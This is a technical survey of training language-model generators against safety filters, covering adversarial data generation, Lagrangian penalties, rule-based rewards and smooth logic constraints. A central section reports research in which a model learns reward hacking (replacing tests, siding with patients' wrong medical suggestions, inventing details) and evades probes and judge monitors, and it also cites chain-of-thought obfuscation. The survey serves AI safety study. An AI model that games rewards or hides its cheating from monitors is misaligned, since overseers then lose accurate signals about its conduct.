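The writer has to change a text enough that the filter misclassifies it, without changing whether the text breaks the rule. Suppose it starts from "If the tablets make you dizzy, leave them off until you feel well" and writes "If the tablets make you dizzy, sit down until you feel well." The new sentence is acceptable but keeps the original's label, "violation", so the loop records a failure when the filter correctly accepts it.

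Selecting the filter's apparent mistakes for retraining makes labelling errors much more common. Suppose 1,000 new sentences are labelled as violations, but 50 are really acceptable. A filter that is right 90% of the time misses 95 of the 950 real violations and correctly accepts 45 of the 50 mislabelled sentences. All 140 look like mistakes and are selected, so 32% of the retraining examples have the wrong label, compared with 5% before selection. This proportion rises as the filter improves, reaching 84% for a filter that is right 99% of the time.

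A writer trained by reinforcement learning can learn to produce these errors because they raise its reward. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter filter at Apple and rewarded the writer for examples on which the filter had a high loss. The writer soon began producing unsafe text when asked for safe examples, and safe text when asked for unsafe ones. The filter classified these examples correctly, but its loss was high because the labels were wrong.

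The effect on ToxicChat was measured with F1, which depends on the threshold for flagging a text, and with the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well the filter ranks violations above acceptable texts across all thresholds.

| Filter's training data | F1 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from a fine-tuned writer | 0.572 | 0.783 |
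| Plus examples from a writer trained by reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

On ToxicChat, ordinary fine-tuning of the writer model on hard examples improved the filter's ranking but lowered its F1. A new threshold might have recovered some of that loss. The same fine-tuning raised F1 by two to four points on three other datasets. Reinforcement learning brought no further improvement on ToxicChat, and after the second round the filter's ranking and F1 were both worse than they had been without the writer model.

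Deng and colleagues guard against this problem by asking the writer's original model to rate each new text for harm from 1 to 5. They keep a text labelled harmful only if it scores at least 3, and one labelled safe only if it scores at most 2. During the writer's training, a text that fools the filter but has the wrong rating counts as a bad example, which removes much of the reward for mislabelling. However, the rater is also a model and can miss violations. If both it and the filter miss a subtle violation, that text drops out of the training data, even though the filter needs to learn from it.

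Ilin and colleagues face the same trade-off when they choose hard examples for the writer to learn from. They discard the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors and keep the other examples with above-average loss. Their largest gain on ToxicChat, a rise in F1 from 0.55 to 0.77, came instead from keeping only synthetic examples that resembled real ones. But the real examples came from ToxicChat's own validation set, so the data they kept also matched the test more closely. Redwood Research avoided many of these problems by having people label every attack, which is slower and limits how many examples the loop can use.

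### The Claude Fable 5 filters

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of retraining in a commercial product. When the model launched in June 2026, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew its safeguards would block some benign requests at first and was working to improve them.

An Amazon report then described a way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new filter blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The filter's success rate against new techniques could be much lower. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

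The new filter also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. After a false positive, a programmer therefore still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. This makes a strict threshold easier to tolerate than if every flagged request were refused.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained its biology filter to reduce false positives. The company revised the constitution, consulted internal and external experts, and generated new training data from the revised rules. The company says the retrained filter flags many fewer benign biology requests than the launch version did. The filter still generally blocks dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, so scientists with legitimate reasons to ask about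 such work will often get the less capable model.

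## Penalising the generator for what the filter catches

Retraining the filter leaves the generator as likely to produce violations as before, so the last step of the loop subtracts a penalty from the generator's reward. A simple version maximises

E[R(x, y) − λ f(x, y)],

where R(x, y) is the task reward, f(x, y) is the filter's score (or a graded score from written rules) and λ is the weight of the penalty. Unlike a penalty that switches on at a threshold, this one grows with the score.

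Suppose the medication assistant's task reward is a rating from patients, who give 1.0 to "You can give these tablets up now that your blood pressure is normal" and 0.6 to "Do not stop taking this medicine without asking your doctor." The filter scores these answers 0.93 and 0.46. The second answer gets a higher total reward only if λ × 0.47 exceeds 0.4, so λ has to be above about 0.85.

Now suppose patients rate "Most people find they can manage without it after a while" at 0.9, and the filter scores it at only 0.22. This violation outscores the acceptable answer by 0.3 + 0.24λ. Raising the weight λ increases that lead because a larger penalty magnifies the filter's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

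### A fixed weight or a budget

With a fixed weight, the developer has to guess how strong the penalty needs to be. If it is too weak, violations persist, and if it is too strong, the generator becomes overly cautious, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, point out. The Lagrangian method lets the developer set a budget d for violations instead, and adjusts the weight during training. The problem is to maximise E[R] subject to E[c] ≤ d, and the Lagrangian combines the two parts:

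E[R] − λ(E[c] − d).

Training alternates between updating the generator to increase this quantity and updating the weight by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(v − d)),

where v is the observed violation rate and η is a step size. If the budget is 1%, the observed rate is 5% and the step size is 10, the weight rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4. A weight of 1.0 becomes 1.4.

The weight falls much more slowly. Even if violations stop completely, the rate is only one percentage point under budget, so each update lowers the weight by 0.1. Undoing the single increase takes four updates. Belouadah and colleagues describe the resulting lag, in which the weight is still small when violations begin and stays large after they have stopped. Training can then swing between unsafe and overcautious behaviour.

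Their remedy adds an immediate correction whenever the generator exceeds its limit on violations. The correction grows with the excess but, to avoid overshooting, shrinks where a small change to the parameters would have a large effect on violations. The remedy brought violations under control faster in simulated navigation and locomotion, but these tasks are very different from writing text.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that also read images, updates the logarithm of the weight by η × λ × (v − d), where v is an average cost. With the same excess and step size as before, a weight of 1.0 rises to about 1.49, but a weight of 0.1 rises only to 0.104. A very low weight therefore recovers slowly. The method also uses a moving average of the cost, which should help when violations are too rare to appear in every batch.

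*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the Lagrangian method to language models. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so that nobody had to weigh one against the other. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model was trained to give the more harmful answer of each pair a higher cost, and to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

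Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, in three rounds, adding new red-team prompts from the second round on. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the original. The researchers also report that the method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weight, which they say risks overemphasising one of them.

They first required every possible answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead. An average can hide serious violations. If nine answers cost −2 and the tenth costs +10, the average is −0.8, even though the tenth is very harmful. Counting violations avoids this cancellation, but the violations could still be concentrated in one kind of answer. If 2% of answers are about changing a dose, the assistant could break the rule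 in half of them and still have an overall violation rate of 1%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change the constraint. One requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

None of these changes removes the dependence on the filter. In practice, v is the rate of violations that the filter detects. If the generator learns to break the rule in ways the filter misses, v falls, and the Lagrangian method reduces the penalty even though the real violation rate has not changed.

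### Penalties compared with filtering afterwards

A developer could also train the generator for usefulness alone and leave the filter to remove violations at run time. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) compares this approach with constrained training in simulated tutoring systems. The policy chooses what to show a student next, and its reward measures the student's engagement, so it can earn a high reward by keeping the student engaged without teaching anything.

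In the simplest test, the policy chooses once between a shortcut, which earns a reward of 1 but breaks the constraint, and teaching, which earns 0.6 and breaks nothing. Ordinary training led the policy to choose the shortcut 99.9% of the time. When a filter then blocked the shortcut, the average reward fell to almost zero because the policy had learned no alternative. Constrained training led it to teach, earning 0.6. Resampling has the same weakness as blocking, because drawing again rarely helps if nearly every answer from a generator is a violation.

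A longer test involved teaching five concepts over five steps, with the shortcut available at every step. The last column below shows the discounted cost of steps without learning as a fraction of the largest possible total.

| Method | Average reward | Use of the shortcut | Steps without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.77 | 93% | 95% |
| Filtering afterwards | 2.94 | 0% | 74% |
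| Constrained training | 3.54 | 30% | 53% |

A policy that always teaches can earn a reward of at most 2.94, which the filtered policy achieved. Constrained training earned 0.60 more, which Olukola and Rahimi treat as an advantage over filtering, but the extra reward comes from the shortcut. The better argument for constrained training is that students learned something in more of the steps. The filter stopped the policy from using the shortcut but didn't train it to choose useful lessons.

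The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the constrained method also blocks lessons whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered. Its results also varied widely between runs. In larger simulations with neural networks, a fixed penalty made no measurable difference at weights from 0.05 to 5. The researchers attribute this to the tiny amount students learned at each step, which left the penalty with almost no signal, so the result is weak evidence about fixed penalties elsewhere.

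### Keeping outputs away from the threshold

A generator trained against a filter usually still runs with that filter in place. The developer might therefore reward it for not being flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, answers that score 0.49 and 0.01 then get the same reward, so training provides no incentive to lower the score once an answer passes. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this pushes outputs towards the threshold, where small errors in the score can change the decision. The filter then blocks more acceptable answers and lets through more violations.

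They prove that, under simple assumptions, the system gets the least value from an answer whose score is exactly at the threshold. Let A(s) be the value of showing an answer with score s, and B(s) the value of rejecting it. Assume that A never rises as the score increases, that B never falls, and that the developer has chosen the best threshold t, where A(t) = B(t). Below t the system shows the answer and gets A(s) ≥ A(t). Above t it rejects the answer and gets B(s) ≥ B(t). The value is therefore never lower than at t.

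For example, suppose the filter's score, s, is the true probability of a violation. Showing an acceptable answer is worth 1, showing a violation −1 and rejecting an answer 0. Showing an answer is then worth 1 − 2s on average, which is 0.98 at a score of 0.01 and 0.02 at 0.49.

Boundary Guidance, the method that Ball and Haupt propose, replaces the reward for passing the filter with

u(x, y) + |f(x, y) − 0.5|,

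where u(x, y) is a usefulness score from a separate reward model. The second term adds 0.01 for an answer that scores 0.49, and 0.49 for one that scores 0.01.

It also adds 0.49 for an answer that scores 0.99, because the filter can easily reject a clear violation. This makes sense only while the filter is running. If someone obtained the generator without its filter, this training could have made it more dangerous. In the example above, every rejected answer is worth zero, so the usefulness score must provide the incentive to write an acceptable answer instead of an obvious violation.

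Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, just over half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers users would have received. A blocked answer got the best score for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness.

| Generator | Harm before | Harm after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
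| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harm fell for every model. The gains in helpfulness were statistically significant for the smallest model and for Gemma, but the changes for the other two models were not. Gemma's helpfulness score was 2.63 before training. Training on the filter term alone also reduced harm and improved helpfulness for every model except the smallest.

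The scores moved away from the threshold as intended. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers to jailbreak prompts that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%. But the main comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't show how much better Boundary Guidance is than simply rewarding answers that pass. Answers during training were also at most 96 tokens long, which leaves little room for a violation to develop gradually.

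### When the generator learns to evade the filter

Moving scores away from the threshold helps only if the scores continue to reflect the rule. A generator can also learn to lower its score while still breaking the rule, which is known as monitor evasion. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward to score well without doing the intended task. The researchers built three training environments in which the model learned to do this without any prompting or preparation:

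| Task | Intended goal | Form of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Pass tests of the program | Replace the tests |
| Medical chat | Agree with a physician's answer | Agree with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | Be detailed, accurate and well written | Invent details |

The medical chat task resembles the medication assistant. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with patients even though correct answers would have earned more. In the biography task, the reward was flawed because it counted detail twice.

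Wong and colleagues ran every experiment with ten random seeds. They trained with GRPO for 400 steps on coding and medical chat and 200 steps on biographies. The model answered without a chain of thought, the written reasoning many models produce before an answer, so the filters evaluated only the answers or the activations that produced them.

One filter was a probe on the model's activations, which the researchers trained on other datasets of related behaviour, such as deception for the coding task. The other was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, which judged outputs using a general description of reward hacking. In the coding task, an answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 points if it was flagged.

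Despite these simple penalties, the model learned to cheat in most coding runs with either filter. It solved slightly more problems honestly after training against the judge than before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe. In both cases, it solved far fewer honestly than when it trained in an environment without the loophole.

### Why an accurate filter can still fail

To find out how much accuracy mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated less accurate filters by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Because these errors have no pattern, the model can't learn to exploit them. Simulated filters with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real filters of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving honest performance. On the coding task, the simulated 70% filter did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which were 76% and 86% accurate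 before training.

Part of the explanation is the average reward for each strategy. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before any penalty. With a 90% filter, it loses 3 points nine times in ten, leaving

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. If its code compiles, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 before penalties. The filter wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, which lowers the average by 0.3, to about 1.25. Trying to solve the problem therefore earns more reward than cheating.

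The same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for trying with a 70% filter, so the average reward can't explain why that filter did comparatively well. Cheating and trying break even at a filter accuracy of 82.5%. The real judge was more accurate than that, but overall accuracy doesn't distinguish missed cheating from honest answers wrongly flagged. Before training, the judge caught 67% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest ones. At these rates, cheating earns about 1.48 and trying about 1.45. For the probe, which caught 51% and wrongly flagged 9.6%, the figures are about 1.97 and 1.26. Before the model had learned to evade either filter, cheating therefore had a slightly higher average reward than trying under the judge, and a much higher one under the probe.

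A simulated filter with 70% accuracy catches 70% of cheating, more than either real filter caught, so some of its advantage over them may come from catching more cheating and not from the randomness of its errors. Randomness still matters as training continues, because a random filter keeps catching the same share of cheating whatever form the cheating takes. If the model finds a kind of cheating that a real filter never flags, the model keeps the full 3.5 points every time, whatever the filter's average accuracy.

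Wong and colleagues found evidence of such evasion with both filters. The model trained against the probe first learned forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activations changed so that the probe gave cheating answers lower scores. The researchers measured this change by running the same answers through the original and trained models. The probe's scores were on average 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations. Training used only the ordinary reward and no gradient from the probe, so a yes-or-no penalty was enough to change what the probe could detect.

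When the model was trained against the judge, features that made cheating harder to recognise became more common in its answers. On the first three seeds, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in that training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. This may be because the judges or their instructions share weaknesses.

More capable judges were harder to evade, although they had all performed similarly in tests before training. After training against GLM 5.1, the model solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

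A probe trained on examples of the exact form of cheating gave better protection than the original probe. The researchers collected these examples from three runs without a filter, and when they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model never learned to cheat. The new probe also suppressed cheating on the other seven seeds, but its scores on those seeds shifted by 0.32, more than the original probe's had. A developer could therefore see little cheating and not realise that the filter was becoming less reliable.

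### Using the filter's signal more carefully

A penalty has to be strong enough to deter cheating. Coding runs with a larger penalty relative to the ordinary reward tended to have less cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but when the filter was a probe, they also tended to have more evasion. In the most extreme setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct program. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote trivial or meaningless answers that the probe didn't flag.

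Screening is a gentler alternative in which the developer leaves flagged answers out of the reward comparison, so the update doesn't directly raise or lower their probability. Because the update never compares a cheat that the filter caught with a similar one that it missed, the model gets less information about how to avoid detection. With screening, the probe's scores on the model's activations didn't shift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, and screening didn't help with judges.

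Even screening with perfect labels failed in 4 of 10 runs. It removed every answer that cheated successfully, but kept failed attempts to cheat and answers that replaced the tests while also solving the problem. These could still earn reward, so the model kept learning to replace the tests. A filter with a lower threshold would remove more of these borderline answers.

Easier problems reduced cheating because honest work on them earned more reward. Without any filter, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs on the hardest set of problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest, where cheating also began about 70 steps later on average.

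Wong and colleagues then combined these findings in the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds to catch more cheating and replaced some hard training examples with easier ones. They also screened with the probes and used a more capable model as the judge.

In medical chat, the simple probe penalty had not helped. The improved version reduced agreement with patients' wrong suggestions by 22.4 percentage points compared with no filter, and the improved judge reduced it by 23.2 points. Both lowered the rate to that of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

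The improved probe caught 75% of cheating answers in tests before training, but also flagged 48% of acceptable ones. Blocking that many acceptable answers would make the probe unusable as a run-time filter. In training, a false positive only removes an example, so developers can use a much lower threshold.

Results for biographies were less consistent. Neither simple penalty helped. The improved judge reduced the share of biographies with invented detail by 86.2 percentage points, which eliminated the problem, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of cheating in tests but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training. Screening and easier examples made this probe's results slightly worse. Even with the improved judge, the source material supported only 32% of the claims in the model's biographies, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

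All these results come from one small model and from environments where the researchers knew exactly what cheating looked like. A larger model might find more sophisticated ways to evade detection, and a developer who doesn't know how a model will cheat can't build such a specific probe.

### Whether to train against filters at all

These results matter for a wider dispute about whether developers should train against their filters. The case for doing so is that the generator will keep producing violations if the filter only reports them. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that models which learn simple forms of reward hacking can go on to more serious misbehaviour, so leaving reward hacking uncorrected is also risky. Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to research how to use a model's internals in training. The medical results support this position,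 since careful use of imperfect filters removed the extra cheating with little or no loss of accuracy.

Others want to keep some filters out of training so that the filters' scores stay informative. Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs break the rule, and the filter has the judge's original error rates, catching 67% of violations and wrongly flagging 3.5% of acceptable outputs. The filter then flags about 9.9% of all outputs. If the generator learns to evade the filter, so that only 20% of violations are caught, the filter flags about 5.2%. The developer sees the flag rate almost halve, although the generator breaks the rule as often as before.

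The same concern applies to the chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for reasoning about reward hacking could keep cheating without showing it in its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's practice was to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, which prevents them from directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look harmless. This may not be enough. Work by Drori and colleagues (2026), which Wong and colleagues also cite, suggests that penalties based only on a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing too.

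The two positions are compatible if a developer trains against some filters and keeps others for checking the result. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they trained with one judge and evaluated with another. But evasion in the coding runs carried over to judges not used in training, so a held-out filter can also become less accurate. It also loses some independence if the developer uses it to choose which version of the generator to release, since this favours versions that the filter happens to misjudge. Such selection exerts much weaker pressure than training, because choosing one of ten versions conveys at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information, while a training run uses the filter's verdicts on thousands of answers.

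A held-out filter is likely to be more useful if it relies on different evidence from the filter used in training. When Wong and colleagues trained the coding model against a probe on layer 22 of 36, the activations shifted mainly at that layer and at layer 18. Scores from the probes on layers 9, 27 and 35 did not fall by a comparable amount, so one of those probes might still have detected cheating that the layer 22 probe no longer did. But the researchers had trained all five probes on the same examples, so the others could easily miss the same kinds of cheating that the layer 22 probe had missed from the start.

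## Turning rules into graded scores or enforcing them exactly

If a filter scores answers only as passing or failing a rule, an answer that tells a patient to throw their tablets away gets the same penalty as one that hints the tablets may be unnecessary. To produce a graded score, a developer can have a model grade each answer against parts of the rule, train a model on labelled examples to approximate the rule, or rewrite the rule as a smooth formula. The developer can also apply the rule directly to the output, which doesn't require a gradient.

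### Grading an answer in parts

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a written policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". They had noticed that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy. A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method then combines these probabilities into the probabilities of five classes, which range from ideal answers to answers with disallowed content. The total reward is

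R(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x, y),

where R is a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φᵢ is the probability of a proposition or class, and wᵢ is its weight.

For the medication assistant, two propositions might be "encourages stopping treatment" and "advises asking a doctor". An ideal answer gives the advice without the encouragement, an acceptable one does neither, and a disallowed one encourages stopping. Suppose the weights are 1, 1/3 and −1, which Mu and colleagues tried for the corresponding classes. If the grader gives "Do not stop taking this medicine without asking your doctor" a 5% chance of encouraging stopping and a 95% chance of advising a doctor, the class probabilities are 0.9025, 0.0475 and 0.05. The rule score is

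0.9025 + 0.0475/3 − 0.05 = 0.868.

The table adds patients' ratings as the helpfulness reward. All the probabilities and ratings are invented.

| Answer | Encourages stopping | Advises a doctor | Rule score | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not stop taking this medicine without asking your doctor." | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.868 | 0.6 | 1.468 |
| "Most people find they can manage without it after a while." | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.727 | 0.9 | 0.173 |
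| "Ask your doctor if you like, but most people manage without it." | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.573 | 0.9 | 1.473 |

The second answer now loses clearly. The third also breaks the rule, but it narrowly wins because it mentions a doctor and the grader mostly misses the encouragement.

Mu and colleagues avoid some of these errors by fitting the weights. For each pair of answers that the policy ranks, the fitting loss is

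max(0, 1 + total of the worse answer − total of the better answer),

so the better answer has to lead by at least 1. Multiplying the three weights by about 4.4 would give the first answer that lead over the third. But if the grader missed the encouragement completely and gave it 0.05, the two answers would have identical features, and no choice of weights could separate their rule scores.

The fitting used four synthetic answers to each of about 6,700 prompts and took a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. Reinforcement learning still trains the generator on the resulting reward, but two violations can now earn different rewards, so a group of only violations can still provide a gradient.

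The main comparison was with a model trained on human safety ratings. Human evaluators judged the answers in the first two results columns below, and an automated grader judged answers to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training data | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Free of unsafe content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
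| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human ratings. The score weights avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding over-refusal equally. A developer who cares much more about unsafe answers might prefer human ratings, since about 4% of the rule-based model's WildChat answers were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the human-ratings model.

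Some of the human-rated model's over-refusal may come from how the researchers collected the ratings. Their first version of the model refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. They added more before making the comparison, but this may not have fully fixed the problem.

The method also needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly on average, and the smallest 43.8%. Larger graders led to fewer over-refusals. Mu and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to use for tasks where people can't easily state the rules, such as judging the quality of an essay.

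### Filters that read the policy

A developer can also give the whole policy to a filter at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that read a developer's policy and reason about whether a text complies. The developer can change the rules just by editing the policy, whereas changing the rules in Anthropic's constitution means retraining the filter, because the constitution affects it through its training data.

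For example, the medication filter wrongly flags "If your face or throat swells, take no more and call an ambulance." The developer could add a sentence to the policy to permit emergency advice about allergic reactions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models provide their full chain of thought, which could help a pharmacist find the part of the policy that led to a mistake. Developers can also choose how much reasoning the models do.

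OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models have modest published accuracy on a strict test. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes giving the models several policies at once and counting a result as correct only if every label matches. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.2% for GPT-5. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy.

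According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the models can be too slow and computationally demanding to run on everything. The models may therefore be more useful as the second stage of a cascade, or for labelling a smaller filter's training data. These results date from October 2025, when OpenAI released the models as a research preview, so they don't reliably show how the approach compares with newer filters.

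The model also has to interpret a policy written in ordinary language. The rule "Never encourage stopping prescribed treatment" doesn't specify whether "A herbal tea does the same job with fewer side effects" counts as encouragement. The pharmacist says it does, but another reader could disagree, so the developer still needs labelled examples to check the model's interpretation.

### Learning a stand-in from examples

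People can often recognise a violation without being able to write down the rule. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, trained a model to stand in for such rules in simulated control tasks. The rules depended on a history of states and actions, such as a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps, so the model had to take earlier steps into account.

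At each step k, the surrogate estimates the probability pₖ that the step is safe, given the history so far. The probability that the whole history is safe is the product p₁p₂…pₙ. Suppose the medication assistant recommends three doses of 20 mg when the daily limit is 40 mg, and the surrogate's probabilities are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.05. Their product is about 0.05, almost entirely because of the third dose. The surrogate can learn these per-step probabilities even though each training example has only one label.

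Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 histories for each task and also labelled shorter stretches within them. The surrogates were about 97% to 99% accurate. A script produced the labels by applying the true rule. Labelling text this way would be much harder. A pharmacist who took 30 seconds per answer would need over 3,300 hours to label 400,000 answers.

The researchers then trained policies against the surrogate, aiming for 90% of histories to obey the true rule. They set a condition on the average logarithm of the surrogate's probability of safety, which is stricter than requiring the average probability to be at least 0.9. If nine histories have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.90, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.50. Policies trained with the stricter condition learned to comply while still earning good rewards, but those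 trained with the ordinary average missed the target in all seven main tasks.

A surrogate's accuracy on collected examples can be very misleading once a generator trains against it. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers, of which 1,000 are violations, and the surrogate correctly classifies 98% of each kind. It accepts 8,820 acceptable answers and 20 violations, so only 0.2% of the answers it accepts are violations. If patients rate every violation above every acceptable answer, those 20 violations are the highest-rated answers that the surrogate accepts. A generator that maximises the rating while satisfying the surrogate will therefore break the rule every time.

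Low and Kumar's policies obeyed the true rule despite this. One likely reason is that they collected the histories from an agent that pursued the same reward without any constraint, so the surrogate had already learned from many of the most rewarding violations. A text generator has far more ways to break a rule, and the training data will cover a smaller share of them.

One way to account for a surrogate's errors is to measure them on separate data. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out labelled examples to estimate the probability of a violation given the classifier's verdict, and requires this probability to stay below a chosen limit. In the ten-sentence example, one in six accepted sentences breaks the rule at a threshold of 0.5, which exceeds a 1% limit. The held-out examples also influence training, which could make the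 estimate too optimistic, so the method uses a conservative test. The estimate can still become outdated if the generator starts producing answers unlike those in the held-out data.

### Replacing logic with smooth functions

If a developer can write the rule as a formula, a surrogate doesn't have to learn it. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. Its robustness score replaces each yes-or-no condition with a margin, which is positive when the condition holds with room to spare and negative when it fails. "And" becomes the minimum of the margins, "or" becomes the maximum, and "always" becomes the minimum over time.

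Suppose dosing software must follow this rule: "The dose is always at most 40 mg, and the patient has either a blood-pressure check within 7 days or a call from the pharmacist within 3." A plan gives doses of 20, 30 and 30 mg, with the check on day 8 and the call on day 4. Dividing milligrams and days by ten puts the margins on similar scales:

- Doses: min(2, 1, 1) = 1.
- Check or call: max(−0.1, −0.1) = −0.1.
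- Whole rule: min(1, −0.1) = −0.1.

The plan breaks the rule because it misses both deadlines by a day, and the margin shows how close it came. However, minimum and maximum have corners where two margins tie, and elsewhere their gradient depends on only one margin. Developers can smooth them with a function called LogSumExp, which Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, use for "or":

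(1/β) log(e^(βa) + e^(βb)),

where a and b are the two margins and a larger β brings the result closer to the maximum. With β at 5, the score for "check or call" is −0.1 + (log 2)/5, or about 0.039. Smoothing both minimums in the same way gives about 0.035 for the whole rule. The smooth score is positive, so it passes a plan that breaks the rule.

Raising β to 20 makes the "check or call" score −0.065, so the plan correctly fails. But for any finite β, LogSumExp can exceed the maximum of two margins by up to (log 2)/β, so some plans that narrowly break the rule still pass. Subtracting that amount prevents this but also rejects some plans that comply. A smooth minimum can fall below the true minimum, so it can also reject plans that comply. For example, three daily doses of 38 mg comply with a margin of 0.2 each, but their smooth score is −0.02 when β is 5.

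DL2, a system for training neural networks with logical constraints, uses losses that are zero when a condition holds and grow as the violation gets larger. It adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies those joined by "or". The plan's loss is 0 for the dose limit plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the two missed deadlines. The total of 0.01 correctly shows a violation. But a plan that meets both deadlines and exceeds the dose limit by 1 mg has a loss of 0.1, ten times as much. This ranking results from the multiplication and may not reflect which plan is more dangerous.

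Another method, semantic loss, sets the penalty to the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, assuming that the model makes each choice independently. Suppose an answer must include a warning if it discusses stopping treatment. If the model discusses stopping 20% of the time and omits the warning 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a violation rate of 2%. The real rate could be as high as 10%, if every answer without a warning discusses stopping.

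These formulas are much less useful for the rule "never encourage stopping prescribed treatment". No measurement of encouragement gives a margin, so a developer would have to use a learned filter's score, including its errors. For the dose rule, a margin can serve as a reward that ranks 390 mg above 400 mg. But its gradient can flow directly into the generator only if the generator outputs numbers, because sampling text tokens is not differentiable.

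### Choosing between candidates

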